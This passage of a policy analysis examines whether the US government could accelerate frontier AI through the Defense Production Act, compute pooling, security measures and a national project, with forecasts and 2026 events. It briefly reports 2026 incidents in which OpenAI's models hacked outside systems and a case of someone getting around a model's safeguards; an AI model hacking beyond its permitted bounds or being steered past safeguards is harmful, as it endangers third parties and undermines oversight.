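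Nvidia could not raise its output to make up the difference, because it depends on factories in Taiwan and South Korea. American courts can penalize a company under their jurisdiction for ignoring a rated order, but the act gives the president no authority over a factory in another country. TSMC's plants in Taiwan could treat a rated order from Nvidia as a request. TSMC's Arizona plants would have to comply, although in 2025 their wafers still went to Taiwan for advanced packaging.

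The Pentagon signed a nonbinding arrangement with South Korea in 2023 under which each side can ask the other to give its defense orders priority. An American president could press either government through tariffs or military aid, but that would be diplomacy, and both governments could refuse.

### Where Title III could add supply

Title III is better suited to raising output because it covers the loans and purchase commitments that can get a factory built. In April 2026 Trump issued a formal finding that transformers, transmission lines and conductors are essential to national defense, so officials can already use Title III for them. Production would rise once a new factory opened, probably a few years later.

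The act would be harder to use for memory chips. "Domestic sources" means businesses in the United States or Canada and, in some circumstances, Australia or Britain, so Micron's American plants could qualify but SK Hynix's and Samsung's plants in South Korea could not. Memory plants are also expensive. In the earlier hypothetical example, the state might owe $4 billion on a single plant if demand collapsed. The 2025 tax and spending law provided $1 billion for all purchases under the act, which would be enough to help several transformer factories but not to cover that liability.

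Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion since 2020, and the Pentagon has asked for much more, about $30.4 billion, for 2027. The largest items the Congressional Research Service lists are chemicals, strategic materials and munitions, so AI would benefit mainly where chipmakers or power companies need the same materials.

### How the government has used the act

In 2026 the Trump administration used the act mostly to pay for energy projects. The table is based on Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

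| Project | Announced | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | June | Up to $425 million |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | June | Up to $75 million |
| Power lines in Virginia and West Virginia | October | Up to $50 million |
| Constitution gas pipeline, Pennsylvania to New York | October | $42 million |
| Oil refinery in Tyler, Texas | October | Not announced |

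These amounts total $592 million, more than half of the $1 billion. *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to keep U.S. coal plants running* (Vergano, 2026) puts the coal money alone at nearly $700 million, including money for two new plants. On October 22 Trump also authorized using the act to expand oil production and refining, but his memorandum named no projects, according to *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026).

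The power lines are probably the most useful of these projects for data centers. They should add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity, enough for roughly 345,000 H100 equivalents at Colossus 2's efficiency. If OpenAI could use all of it today, it would gain less than two weeks, but the work will take two years and the lines also serve other customers. Some of the benefit might also have come without the defense funds. Boudreau (2026) reports in *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* that the department turned to these funds as an older infrastructure grant was running out.

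Refurbished coal plants avoid the queue for gas turbines, so they could supply power sooner than new plants. They add to the total power supply only where they would otherwise have closed or produced less.

Politics may also influence who gets the money. Roll Call reports that the administration announced several of the October projects alongside Republicans in competitive races. An AI program under the same law could face similar pressure to build where a project would help a candidate, even if another site could open sooner.

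### The threat against Anthropic

During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of Claude, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned the company on February 24, 2026, that he might use the Defense Production Act to obtain its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued the next day that whether an order was legal would depend on what it demanded.

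The government would have a strong legal case if it demanded faster access to the same service that other customers buy. Agencies regularly use priority ratings this way, including for software. But Anthropic was already selling Claude to the military, so faster access was not what the Pentagon wanted.

A demand for Claude without the contractual restrictions is a closer case. The government could argue that the model stays the same and only the terms of sale change. It could also point to Title I's wording, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of what it sells, and that Claude without them is a product it doesn't offer to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation wording arguably favors the government. But he cites James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who found that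 presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. Some federal agencies believe the act lets them demand products that a company doesn't normally make. Baker replies that Congress would have had to say so clearly, and didn't. Courts have also become skeptical of sweeping powers that rest on ambiguous laws. The government's best textual argument is that the act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology.

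Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a judge refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant that power. The government's position would be stronger against Anthropic because the Defense Production Act authorizes compulsion, unlike the older law used in the Apple cases. Anthropic could still argue that training a model involves editorial choices, and that forced retraining would violate the First Amendment by making the company express values it rejects. The Supreme Court has not settled whether the First Amendment protects such choices.

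Courts never had to decide any of this, because the government banned Anthropic's products instead of compelling the company to supply them. Rozenshtein noted before the ban that the two responses are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a risk and the other treats its technology as indispensable. The threat of an order can be enough to make a company give in, but Anthropic did not.

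### Whether the act could pool developers' compute

Pooling the resources of the five best-equipped developers could put the largest project up to eleven months ahead. No president has tried to use the act for this, and the legality of doing so would depend on whether the government wanted computing time, whole data centers or the developers' research.

Computing time is the easiest to obtain. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle already sell it, so the government could buy it with a rated order on ordinary terms. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from such companies, so the government could take over a large part of that compute by ordering from the owners, without demanding anything from either developer.

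An order for most of the country's AI chips would raise a further problem. Before controlling the distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting that market. AI chips are scarce, but it would be harder to show that national defense requires one enormous training run, unless the country was at war or a rival was close to AGI.

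Taking control of data centers that companies use themselves, such as Meta's, would depend on the president's power under the Defense Production Act to allocate "facilities". Opponents would say that Congress never meant a few words from 1950 to let a president merge an industry. The government would reply that Congress wrote the act to direct the economy, and that officials used it in the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper. But companies still run their own factories when a metal is rationed, while pooling data centers would put several competitors' facilities under one management. The original act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. A court might conclude that the president can't use the allocation power to regain it.

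Research would be the hardest resource to pool by force. An order to combine unreleased algorithms or build a joint model looks like a demand for a new product, as in the retraining case. Title I's priority power also excludes employment contracts, so researchers could quit. The government might then have the chips without the people who know how to use them, and would lose the benefit of sharing results between research teams.

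Compensation would make pooling expensive but would not prevent it. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Colossus 2's cost is about $33,000 per H100 equivalent. At that rate, spread over four years, 100 days on all the chips the five developers used at the end of 2025 would cost about $14 billion, before electricity and staff. If their compute has since quadrupled, the figure is $55 billion. The market price could be much higher during a shortage.

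Customers who lost their computing time would have a weaker claim. During the First World War, the government took a steelmaker's entire output, so the steelmaker could not fulfill its contract with a buyer. The Supreme Court denied the buyer compensation in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923).

The strength of a free-speech objection also depends on what the government orders. A cloud company ordered to supply computing time would have a weak objection, because supplying it expresses no opinion. A developer forced to train a model with values chosen by the government would have a stronger one. The government could avoid this objection by building its own model, but it would need to find researchers willing to do the work.

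A voluntary agreement avoids most of these problems because the companies consent. It could let them share chips, results and safety methods with some protection from antitrust suits, and their own researchers could keep working. The government might still use the threat of Title I to get them to negotiate. During the pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used such agreements to coordinate information among medical suppliers. Combining frontier research would require far more trust between competitors, and any of them could withdraw.

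Compulsion would probably also be slow. Rozenshtein expects that a developer would comply with an order under protest and immediately ask a court to block it, which a court can do within days. A year of litigation would use up the eleven months. During a major war, judges might be more willing to defer to the president, and Congress could pass a new law authorizing pooling directly.

### Powers that can also slow AI

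The Defense Production Act does not favor AI over other uses. A rated order for missiles or military radios could move ahead of an AI company's order for chips or electrical equipment. The Pentagon is trying to replace munitions used against Iran, so it may have more urgent uses for the act than data centers.

Emergency electricity orders can also increase or reduce the grid power available to data centers. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can order power plants and grid operators to change how they produce and deliver electricity during an emergency. Since 2025 the Energy Department has used this power to keep coal plants open past their planned retirement, which leaves more electricity for everyone, including data centers. An October 2026 order can instead move data centers to backup power.

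A data center with enough backup generators could keep computing, although the fuel would cost more than grid power, while one without them would have to pause some of its work. If a developer lost all its computing for 50 hours a year, its compute for the year would fall by 0.6% and it would be about a day and a half behind. Such orders might help developers in the long run, because a utility that can count on data centers to leave the grid in an emergency may be willing to connect more of them.

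## Whether a government could run a frontier AI project

A government that obtained enough chips, by buying or requisitioning them, would still need people who could use them well. Its success would depend on state capacity, the ability to hire, buy, build, make decisions and keep secrets well enough to carry out its plans. The American government had ample state capacity during the Manhattan Project, but it did not have to outbid companies that pay their researchers in shares.

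### Pay

Most federal professionals can't earn more than $197,200 in 2026, the cap shown in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026) for its staff around Dallas. Agencies can pay senior scientists up to $228,000, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026). At OpenAI, stock-based pay alone averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people, Fortune (2026) reports. That is 6.6 times the maximum for senior federal scientists, and leading researchers presumably get much more than the average.

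Salaries would be a minor expense, so the obstacle to hiring researchers is the government's pay caps. Paying 1,000 researchers $1.5 million each would cost $1.5 billion a year, or 0.6% of an Apollo-sized budget. Congress could exempt the project from the caps, but cash might not attract people who expect their shares to multiply in value. If AI companies go public, thousands of their employees could become rich, and some might then accept a pay cut to work on a national project.

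### Clearances and foreign-born researchers

People who handle classified work need a security clearance. ClearanceJobs (2026), a recruitment site that publishes government figures, put the wait for a Top Secret clearance in industry at 227 days in early fiscal 2026, leaving out the slowest tenth of cases. A newer ClearanceJobs count that includes those cases puts the average at 243 days. Investigators take 97 of those days and officials then take 126 to decide, so hiring more investigators would shorten less than half of the wait.

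GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that agencies had missed their time targets for nearly every phase of the security clearance process, and that initial Top Secret clearances took longer each year from 2022 to 2025. In a separate audit, GAO found that 86% of the timeliness data it analyzed were inaccurate, so any single average may be unreliable.

Eight months is a long wait for a project that might gain at most eleven months from pooling. Researchers could do unclassified work in the meantime, so the project would not lose the whole eight months. The reserve of outside experts that Trump ordered in June could also help if officials cleared its members in advance.

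The US government normally gives security clearances only to citizens, which would exclude some researchers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the security consultancy Gladstone AI, quotes a senior researcher at a leading American developer who put the foreign-born share of researchers at "well over 50%". This is one person's estimate, and it includes the many foreign-born researchers who have become citizens. The report suggests expanding Limited Access Authorizations, which let noncitizens see some classified material.

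Suppose the project loses a quarter of its researchers this way. If compute can partly replace people, the earlier formula for research output, with equal weights on compute and researchers, gives a drop of about 13%, and three years of work would take five and a half months longer. If compute can't replace them at all, output falls by 25% and the same work takes an extra year.

*Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed both immigration limits and nationalization as risks when it filed to go public. In 2025 the administration introduced a $100,000 fee for some skilled-worker visas, though courts have blocked its collection. Such a fee is less than 7% of average annual stock pay at OpenAI, so it would rarely stop a frontier developer from hiring a top researcher, but a citizenship requirement would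 rule out anyone who isn't a citizen.

### Buying, budgeting and leadership

The European Commission proposed its AI gigafactories in the same month that xAI began clearing land for Colossus 2. The xAI site is running, while the EU has not yet chosen its builders. xAI moved faster partly because it did not need new legal powers or money from many governments.

The US Energy Department also underestimated how fast a company could build. In December 2024, its officials told Harris and Harris that nobody could assemble more than one gigawatt of power in one place within a couple of years. xAI's Colossus 2 passed one gigawatt in less than two years. Harris and Harris suspect the officials were considering only low-carbon power, while xAI used gas turbines.

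Annual budgets would be a problem throughout the project. When Congress misses its deadline, a stopgap law generally holds agencies to the previous year's spending and bars new programs. A rival whose compute grows fourfold a year would double its compute during a six-month stopgap. Harris and Harris recommend "no-year" funding, which an agency can keep until it spends it, but Congress rarely grants this because Congress would lose some control over the agency.

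According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. That is more than a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project would spend in a year. The company has also committed to spend about $800 billion on compute. A government agency would need special authority from Congress to commit that much.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department unit that evaluates frontier models, can afford only a small technical staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. That would pay about 44 people at the top federal salary, with nothing left for computers, or cover the average stock pay of fewer than seven OpenAI employees.

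CAISSI has had trouble keeping a leader as well. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of CAISSI's parent institute has filled in since. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the center, and that the administration then planned to move three of the center's senior staff to the White House.

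This is only indirect evidence about a national project, because CAISI tests models and doesn't build them. The Energy Department's laboratories have far more staff and decades of experience with supercomputers, and a project that a president cared about would get more money and attention. But frequent changes of leadership also hurt Strategic Computing, which had a much larger budget than CAISI.

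### Three ways to organize the work

The government could hire the researchers itself, own a site that a contractor runs, or direct private developers. The table compares each design with today's companies.

| Design | What would be faster | What would be slower |
|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | Access to secret intelligence, federal land and priority orders | Hiring, budgeting and catching up without a frontier model |
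| Government-owned site run by a contractor | Sharing results among the researchers who join, and building in strong security from the start | Construction, clearances and approval of contracts |
| Private developers under state direction | Permits, power and warnings about threats | Approval of major decisions, new security rules and disputes over terms |

A government laboratory would start furthest behind. As Vinh Nguyen argues at CFR, the government can't outbuild the companies whose computers and models its security agencies depend on, so it tries to influence them through contracts. A new laboratory would have to get a model and its training code from those companies, or spend a year or more recreating both.

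A contractor-run site avoids some of these problems. Contractors' employees are not on the federal pay scale, although a law limits how much of each person's pay the government will reimburse. Contractors already run most of the Energy Department's laboratories, and they ran the Manhattan Project's factories. Harris and Harris suggest that the department could fund a group of federally sponsored research centers to oversee a project. The site would still take two years or more to build.

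Directing private developers would disrupt research the least, because existing teams would keep their code and chips. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists and found that most of those from energy, defense and national security doubted the government could run a frontier project day to day. They conclude that a project would have to be a public-private partnership in which the government supervises and closely monitors security and control of the AI. Investors would keep some of the profits, and the government would pay for security and oversight. This design is probably the fastest of the three, but it works only if companies and officials can agree on terms, and Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to do so.

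### The case for central direction

Harris and Harris argue for a national project mainly on security grounds. They believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer, so the United States has no real lead to protect until it secures them. Researchers told them that a ten-minute explanation of certain algorithmic ideas could let a rival train frontier models ten times more efficiently. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone steal the company's most valuable model, and said OpenAI knew about them for months without fixing them.

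Most of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and Harris and Harris redacted many details, so outsiders can't check how widespread the problem is. In one public case, a former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets for Chinese companies, which shows that the danger is real but not that every developer is compromised.

Their argument for coordination is easier to accept. Intelligence agencies know about threats that developers don't, and developers know about capabilities that the government learns of late or only through company policy teams. A central project could combine this knowledge and decide when to favor speed over security. Regular briefings could achieve some of this without a merger. Harris and Harris recommend such briefings whether or not a national project goes ahead.

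They say little about duplicated work, apart from a footnote that favors concentrating investors' money in one project. They want the government to secure existing research and delay Chinese research before it pushes American research forward, so bringing AGI sooner is not their main reason for proposing the project.

### What strict security would cost

The usual scale for AI security runs from level 1 to level 5. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers, and level 5 should stop their top-priority operations. One expert told Harris and Harris in 2025 that level 4 would take one and a half to two years to reach. Several experts thought level 5 would require entirely new data centers.

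At level 5, the model would run on a completely isolated network. Researchers would have to wait for someone to inspect any new open-source software they wanted, and security staff would inspect every device. Vetting would include questions about relatives and travel, and people might have to hand over their personal phones and laptops. Harris and Harris accept that such measures slow research and frustrate researchers.

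If security reduces the pace of research by a fraction c, work that would take T years takes T / (1 − c) years. For a goal three years away, a 10% slowdown adds four months and a 20% slowdown adds nine. If pooling would otherwise bring this goal forward by the full eleven months, to 25 months from now, a 31% slowdown would cancel the gain. For a goal five years away, an 18% slowdown would cancel the same gain. Nobody has measured the slowdown for frontier research, so a secure project could plausibly finish either before or after today's companies.

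A government that cares who gets AGI second may still find security worth the delay. If security keeps Chinese developers from copying American methods, it could lengthen an American lead even while delaying the first AGI. It brings the first AGI forward only if it prevents attacks that would have caused a longer delay than security does. A one-in-four chance of losing a year to sabotage is an expected loss of three months, a third of the delay from the 20% slowdown.

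Some protections hardly slow research. A former special forces operator told Harris and Harris that an attack costing less than $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data center, and the center's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris estimate that preventing the attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. A government could insist on protections like this without taking over any research.

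The strictest security also conflicts with pooling the country's AI chips. A training run on most of those chips would need many campuses, but intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that links between distant campuses would be too vulnerable, even over dedicated fiber. A project would therefore have to accept weaker security or a much smaller run.

### Rivalry or consolidation

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, considers what would change if one project replaced the competing ones. Combining their compute could speed up American research, but more bureaucracy and less innovation could slow it down. China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently than the US. It might also try to slow the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Forethought is unsure of the net effect.

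A merger would also remove one reason to hurry, since developers now rush partly to beat one another. A larger American lead over China could let the project slow down near the end to work on safety. But leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to pause.

Forethought's best guess is that centralization would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing developers have the expertise to expose one another's misconduct, and they have to sell their best models to customers to keep up. A single project could keep its best systems for itself and its government. Forethought doubts that any checks and balances the project adopted would hold once it became powerful. Harris and Harris also fear concentrated power, and they admit that oversight takes time to set up and slows progress.

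Adam Thierer objects to government control on economic grounds in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He describes markets as a discovery process, in which competing companies find out which ideas work. Under government control, he argues, officials would have to choose which companies and technical solutions to support. He applies this argument both to outright ownership and to "soft" nationalization, such as equity stakes. It is weaker for soft nationalization, because a government with a small stake need not choose a company's research methods.

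A hypothetical example shows when Thierer's argument matters most. Five developers each pursue a different idea, and each has a 20% chance of a breakthrough in a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A merged project pursues two of the ideas, with 2.5 times the compute for each. If quadrupling compute only doubles the pace, as in Gan's model, each idea's chance rises to 30%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 51%.

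If all five developers were instead running the same experiments, together they would have only a 20% chance, and a merged project that spread its compute over five different ideas would raise it to 67%. A merger therefore helps if developers mostly repeat each other's work and the new managers use the savings to try more things. The Manhattan Project's leaders, for example, backed rival ways of making bomb material. But managers with one budget may be tempted to cut the least promising approach, which competitors could have continued.

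Developers seem to duplicate some of each other's work and do some that is distinct. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's best available model on many tests, so two companies had independently built much the same thing. Yet DeepSeek had combined three fairly simple techniques that Harris and Harris credit with making its training more than ten times as efficient. They think American developers find similar improvements internally. If so, some of those discoveries are duplicates, and a merger would let developers share them sooner.

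A project that merged several governments' efforts would be even harder to manage. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores how countries could build AGI together. The delays to the European gigafactories suggest that such a project would start slowly.

### Whether AI agents remove the staffing limit

AI agents now do much of the work that a government would otherwise need researchers for. In February 2025, people at frontier developers told Harris and Harris that AI already wrote as much as half of their company's code, and they expected 75% by the end of the year. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee rose by about 371% in a year, but that could reflect demand for Claude more than faster research.

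Agents would make a small project more capable without necessarily closing the gap with companies. If each researcher could do the work of five, a project with 200 cleared people could do what once took 1,000. But a company with 1,000 researchers would have the same agents and still do five times as much as the project. The government's shortage of people would stop mattering only if extra researchers added little to what agents and compute could do alone. A government that had pooled the country's chips would then have an advantage over any single company.

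A government project would need the best AI agents, which private companies own. The agents would also have to work on the project's isolated network, without many of the online tools they normally use. Harris and Harris warn that attackers could get in through coding assistants, so security staff would have to check the agents too. Agents might shorten background checks by gathering records faster, but the project would still have to wait for Congress to pass a budget.

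A project with few people would also make Forethought's worry about power more serious. One frontier researcher told Harris and Harris that a single executive might eventually be the only person with access to a developer's most advanced work. A government could require several people to approve each major decision, and perhaps some instructions to the AI. Agents can work around the clock, so waiting for those approvals could become one of the slowest parts of the project.

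## Forecasts and triggers of a Manhattan-scale AGI project

Many people expect the United States to start a frontier AI project, though a government would find one hard to run. The best-known prediction is in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. In the chapter *The Project*, he predicted that the mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027, and that a government AGI project would be underway by 2028 at the latest. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster would go up at record speed. He did not think this required outright nationalization, since developers might "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, and work with the Pentagon much as Boeing does.

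### The forecasts

Manifold's *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* turned his prediction into a bet with play money. A "yes" bet wins only if a US government project moves at least 200 core researchers to a secure location, is primarily a national security effort, and spends a trillion dollars on compute before 2029. An Apollo-sized program that began in January 2027 would have spent only about $490 billion by the deadline, so "yes" bettors could lose even if the government started something most people would call a Manhattan Project.

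Another market, Manifold's *US or China has created a public AI “Manhattan Project”*, has a threshold a hundred times lower. It counts any public investment of at least $10 billion by either country in a single AI project, or the nationalization of a developer worth that much. Ten billion dollars is about four days of the private spending that TrendForce forecast for 2026.

Other forecasts concern government control. Kalshi, an exchange where people bet money, has a market on whether the US government will take "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 2030. Metaculus, where forecasters don't bet, has a similar question, *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), with a deadline one year earlier. Another Metaculus question is whether the group that builds the first AGI will be part of a government project.

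In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy who would build the first system to meet "AIR-10", the paper's threshold for advanced AI. The respondents' answers are conditional on an American project building it first, by 2035.

| What has to happen | Deadline | Probability | Date of forecast |
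|---|---|---|---|
| A secure US project spends $1 trillion on compute | Before 2029 | 40% | December 2024 |
| The US or China puts $10 billion into one AI project | 2027 | 42% | April 2026 |
| The same | 2030 | 77% | April 2026 |
| The US takes operational control of an AI company or project (Kalshi) | Before 2030 | 40% | June 2026 |
| The US takes control of an AI company or project (Metaculus) | Before 2029 | 20% | November 2025 |
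| The first AGI comes from a government project | None | 11% | October 2025 |
| A US government-led project builds the first AIR-10 | 2035 | 34% | Not dated |

The market prices deserve little weight. Octagon AI reports that traders had exchanged only 419 contracts on the Kalshi question, each worth at most a dollar. In April 2026, the price fell nine points and recovered two days later for no known reason. The Manifold market on the $10 billion question is also tiny.

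The workshop's average of 34% is more informative because participants first studied who had developed comparable inventions, such as the computer and the atomic bomb. They still disagreed widely, with policy experts averaging 40% and forecasters 28%. The average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%. Of the 34%, participants gave 14 percentage points to a government-led consortium and 9 to a single private contractor. A government laboratory, a nationalized company and legal compulsion together received 11 points. About two-thirds of the probability went to arrangements that could leave developers privately owned.

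Metaculus also collects forecasts of when such a project will launch. *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (Anthony, 2020) had a median answer of November 22, 2027 in October 2025. By July 2026 the median had moved three months later, to February 19, 2028, with a range from that month to July 2033.

An early start date is compatible with the 11% chance that a government project builds the first AGI. If a project had a 50% chance of starting before AGI arrives, the 11% figure would imply that, once started, it had about a one-in-five chance of building AGI first. Many forecasters may therefore expect a project to start too late or move too slowly to build the first AGI.

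### How they stand in December 2026

No known government project meets any of the three conditions in the trillion-dollar market or pools private compute, as Berg and Ho's definition requires. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs until the end of 2028. He was right that frightening demonstrations of AI hacking would get officials' attention, but officials have not responded with a project. Private companies are now spending about a trillion dollars a year on data centers and chips, so the government has less reason to pay for a giant cluster itself.

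The $10 billion market is closer to resolving. China's national AI fund has $9 billion, though it spreads the money over many companies. The Pentagon's planned $29.5 billion for AI computing in 2027 might qualify if Congress approves the money. The $33.3 billion gas plant in Ohio, intended to power an AI campus, would qualify if it counts as an AI project. A single budget vote could make this forecast come true even if no one were trying to build AGI.

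Forecasts of nationalization also depend on how the term is defined. Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* excludes relationships like those between the government and its military contractors. Aschenbrenner expected that kind of relationship, so he could be right while the market recorded no nationalization. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026), in the Cairo Review of Global Affairs, instead describes a scale of control. Governments first demand information, then attach conditions to access and release, then build classified versions and direct computing capacity. They would seize a company only after that, or in a crisis. On this scale, Washington has mostly reached the first step and has briefly tried the second.

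### Scenarios and exercises

AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, describes government actions in detail. In the scenario, China begins to centralize its AI research in one national effort in mid-2026. In early 2027, China steals the leading American developer's best model, and the US government tightens its control over that company. As of 2026, the date for the theft has not arrived, and there is no public sign of the Chinese merger, since China's leading developers still compete for customers and investors.

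*AI 2040*, a newer scenario from the same group, AI Futures, draws on tabletop exercises and conversations with AI company staff, policymakers and national security experts. In a tabletop exercise, people play officials and company leaders and respond to events that an organizer describes. These exercises can reveal gaps in a plan, such as two agencies each expecting the other to secure a data center, and show which powers people try to use under pressure.

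A wargame cannot show how likely government intervention is, because the organizer chooses the crisis and may even choose players who already expect AGI soon. A player can also nationalize a company in one turn, whereas a president would face lawsuits, resignations and Congress. The AI Futures Project makes a more modest argument for writing scenarios, which is that many policies look sound until someone tries to describe, step by step, how they would succeed.

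### What could set off a project

A Chinese breakthrough is the trigger closest to the Commission's original argument for racing. Chinese developers have come much closer to the frontier since DeepSeek released R1, but no American project has followed. One reason may be that the gap narrowed gradually, with no single day on which China plainly took the lead. Washington can also respond by restricting chip exports to China, which slows Chinese developers without disrupting American ones. A clear Chinese lead, especially in military uses, would be a much stronger trigger.

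Aschenbrenner thought it fairly likely that the discovery of Chinese spies inside American AI developers would be a major factor in triggering a government AGI project. A theft would strengthen the case for government security more than the case for government research. The thief would have the model but not enough chips to run it on the same scale or train many successors. The strict security that officials would probably impose might also delay American AGI.

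An AI-enabled disaster could lead a government to speed up AI development or to restrict it. The nearest case so far is the series of incidents in 2026 in which OpenAI's models hacked outside systems. *Trump's AI “constitution” crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Washington's response as an industry promise to police itself. A disaster that killed many people would probably bring much stricter control, but the purpose of that control might be to stop dangerous models. A government would be more likely to speed up development if it blamed a foreign state and thought better AI was the only defense.

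The military's need for AI has already brought the US government into conflict with a developer. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and argues that a state that depends on such models will demand assured access. Yet when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon moved its work to other developers. A government takeover would be more tempting if only one company had a capability that the military considered essential.

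A war over Taiwan would increase demand for an AGI project but cut off most of its new chips. If the war stopped all deliveries today and the government pooled the compute of the five best-equipped developers, the project would have 3.5 times OpenAI's compute, based on the developers' relative sizes in late 2025. Without the war, OpenAI would reach that amount by itself in about eleven months if its compute kept growing fourfold a year. After that, the project would have less compute than OpenAI would have had in peacetime.

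During a Taiwan war, pooling developers' chips would be far more valuable than it is now, because no developer could match the combined supply by buying more. But the armed forces would want some of the chips, and most further progress would have to come from better algorithms. A war could therefore make a Manhattan-style project much more likely while delaying AGI.

### What Washington did in 2026

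In the government's main order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2, 2026), President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary system for testing models before release. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory license.

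According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, a draft in May had allowed 90 days for officials to test a model before its developer's partners received it. If a developer finished a new model every three months, its partners would have been one model behind. Even that delay would have had a limited effect on AGI, because developers can use a model in their own research while officials test it. The larger effect would have been to delay revenue, some of which pays for chips.

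The system soon looked less voluntary. In June, according to the Cairo Review, the government temporarily restricted Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, because officials believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the problem was too limited to justify a broad restriction. The government had delayed a model that its developer considered ready, and there was no settled procedure for resolving the disagreement.

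On September 29, Trump signed an order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, but the new name did not create a project (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with the White House. Basu reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which leaves the government no obvious way to enforce it. It mentions possible future laws or regulations, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

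Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the June order and that month's memorandum on national security AI as a turn away from the administration's hands-off policy. This view fits what officials did about access and release, but they have done much less to limit how fast companies train new models.

Governments could probably delay AGI by more than they could hasten it. Pooling developers saves at most about eleven months at recent growth rates. In the AI 2040 scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is a recommendation. Both governments would have to enforce limits for years, but they would not need more chips or researchers to do it.

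### Proposals for public ownership

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed much deeper state involvement. *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, which Sanders estimates would create a fund of nearly $7 trillion. An independent commission would run the fund and could block company decisions that hurt the public, according to *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026).

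The plan is meant to share wealth and power, and would not directly fund compute. A 5% annual dividend on $7 trillion would be $350 billion, more than an Apollo-sized program would cost in a year. If companies had to pay that in cash, they would have less to spend on chips. The commission might also delay a dangerous model. The proposal's stake of exactly 50% would fall just short of the majority ownership that Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* requires for "hard" nationalization.

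Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes financial failure as a different trigger. The government would turn the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control. This could preserve research teams that would otherwise break up, so AGI might arrive sooner than if the companies closed. It would probably still arrive later than if investors had kept funding the companies, unless Congress replaced that money.

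The Cairo Review also points to Trump's interest in public stakes in AI companies and to a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence. It reads the bill as early contingency planning.

### Likely or inevitable?

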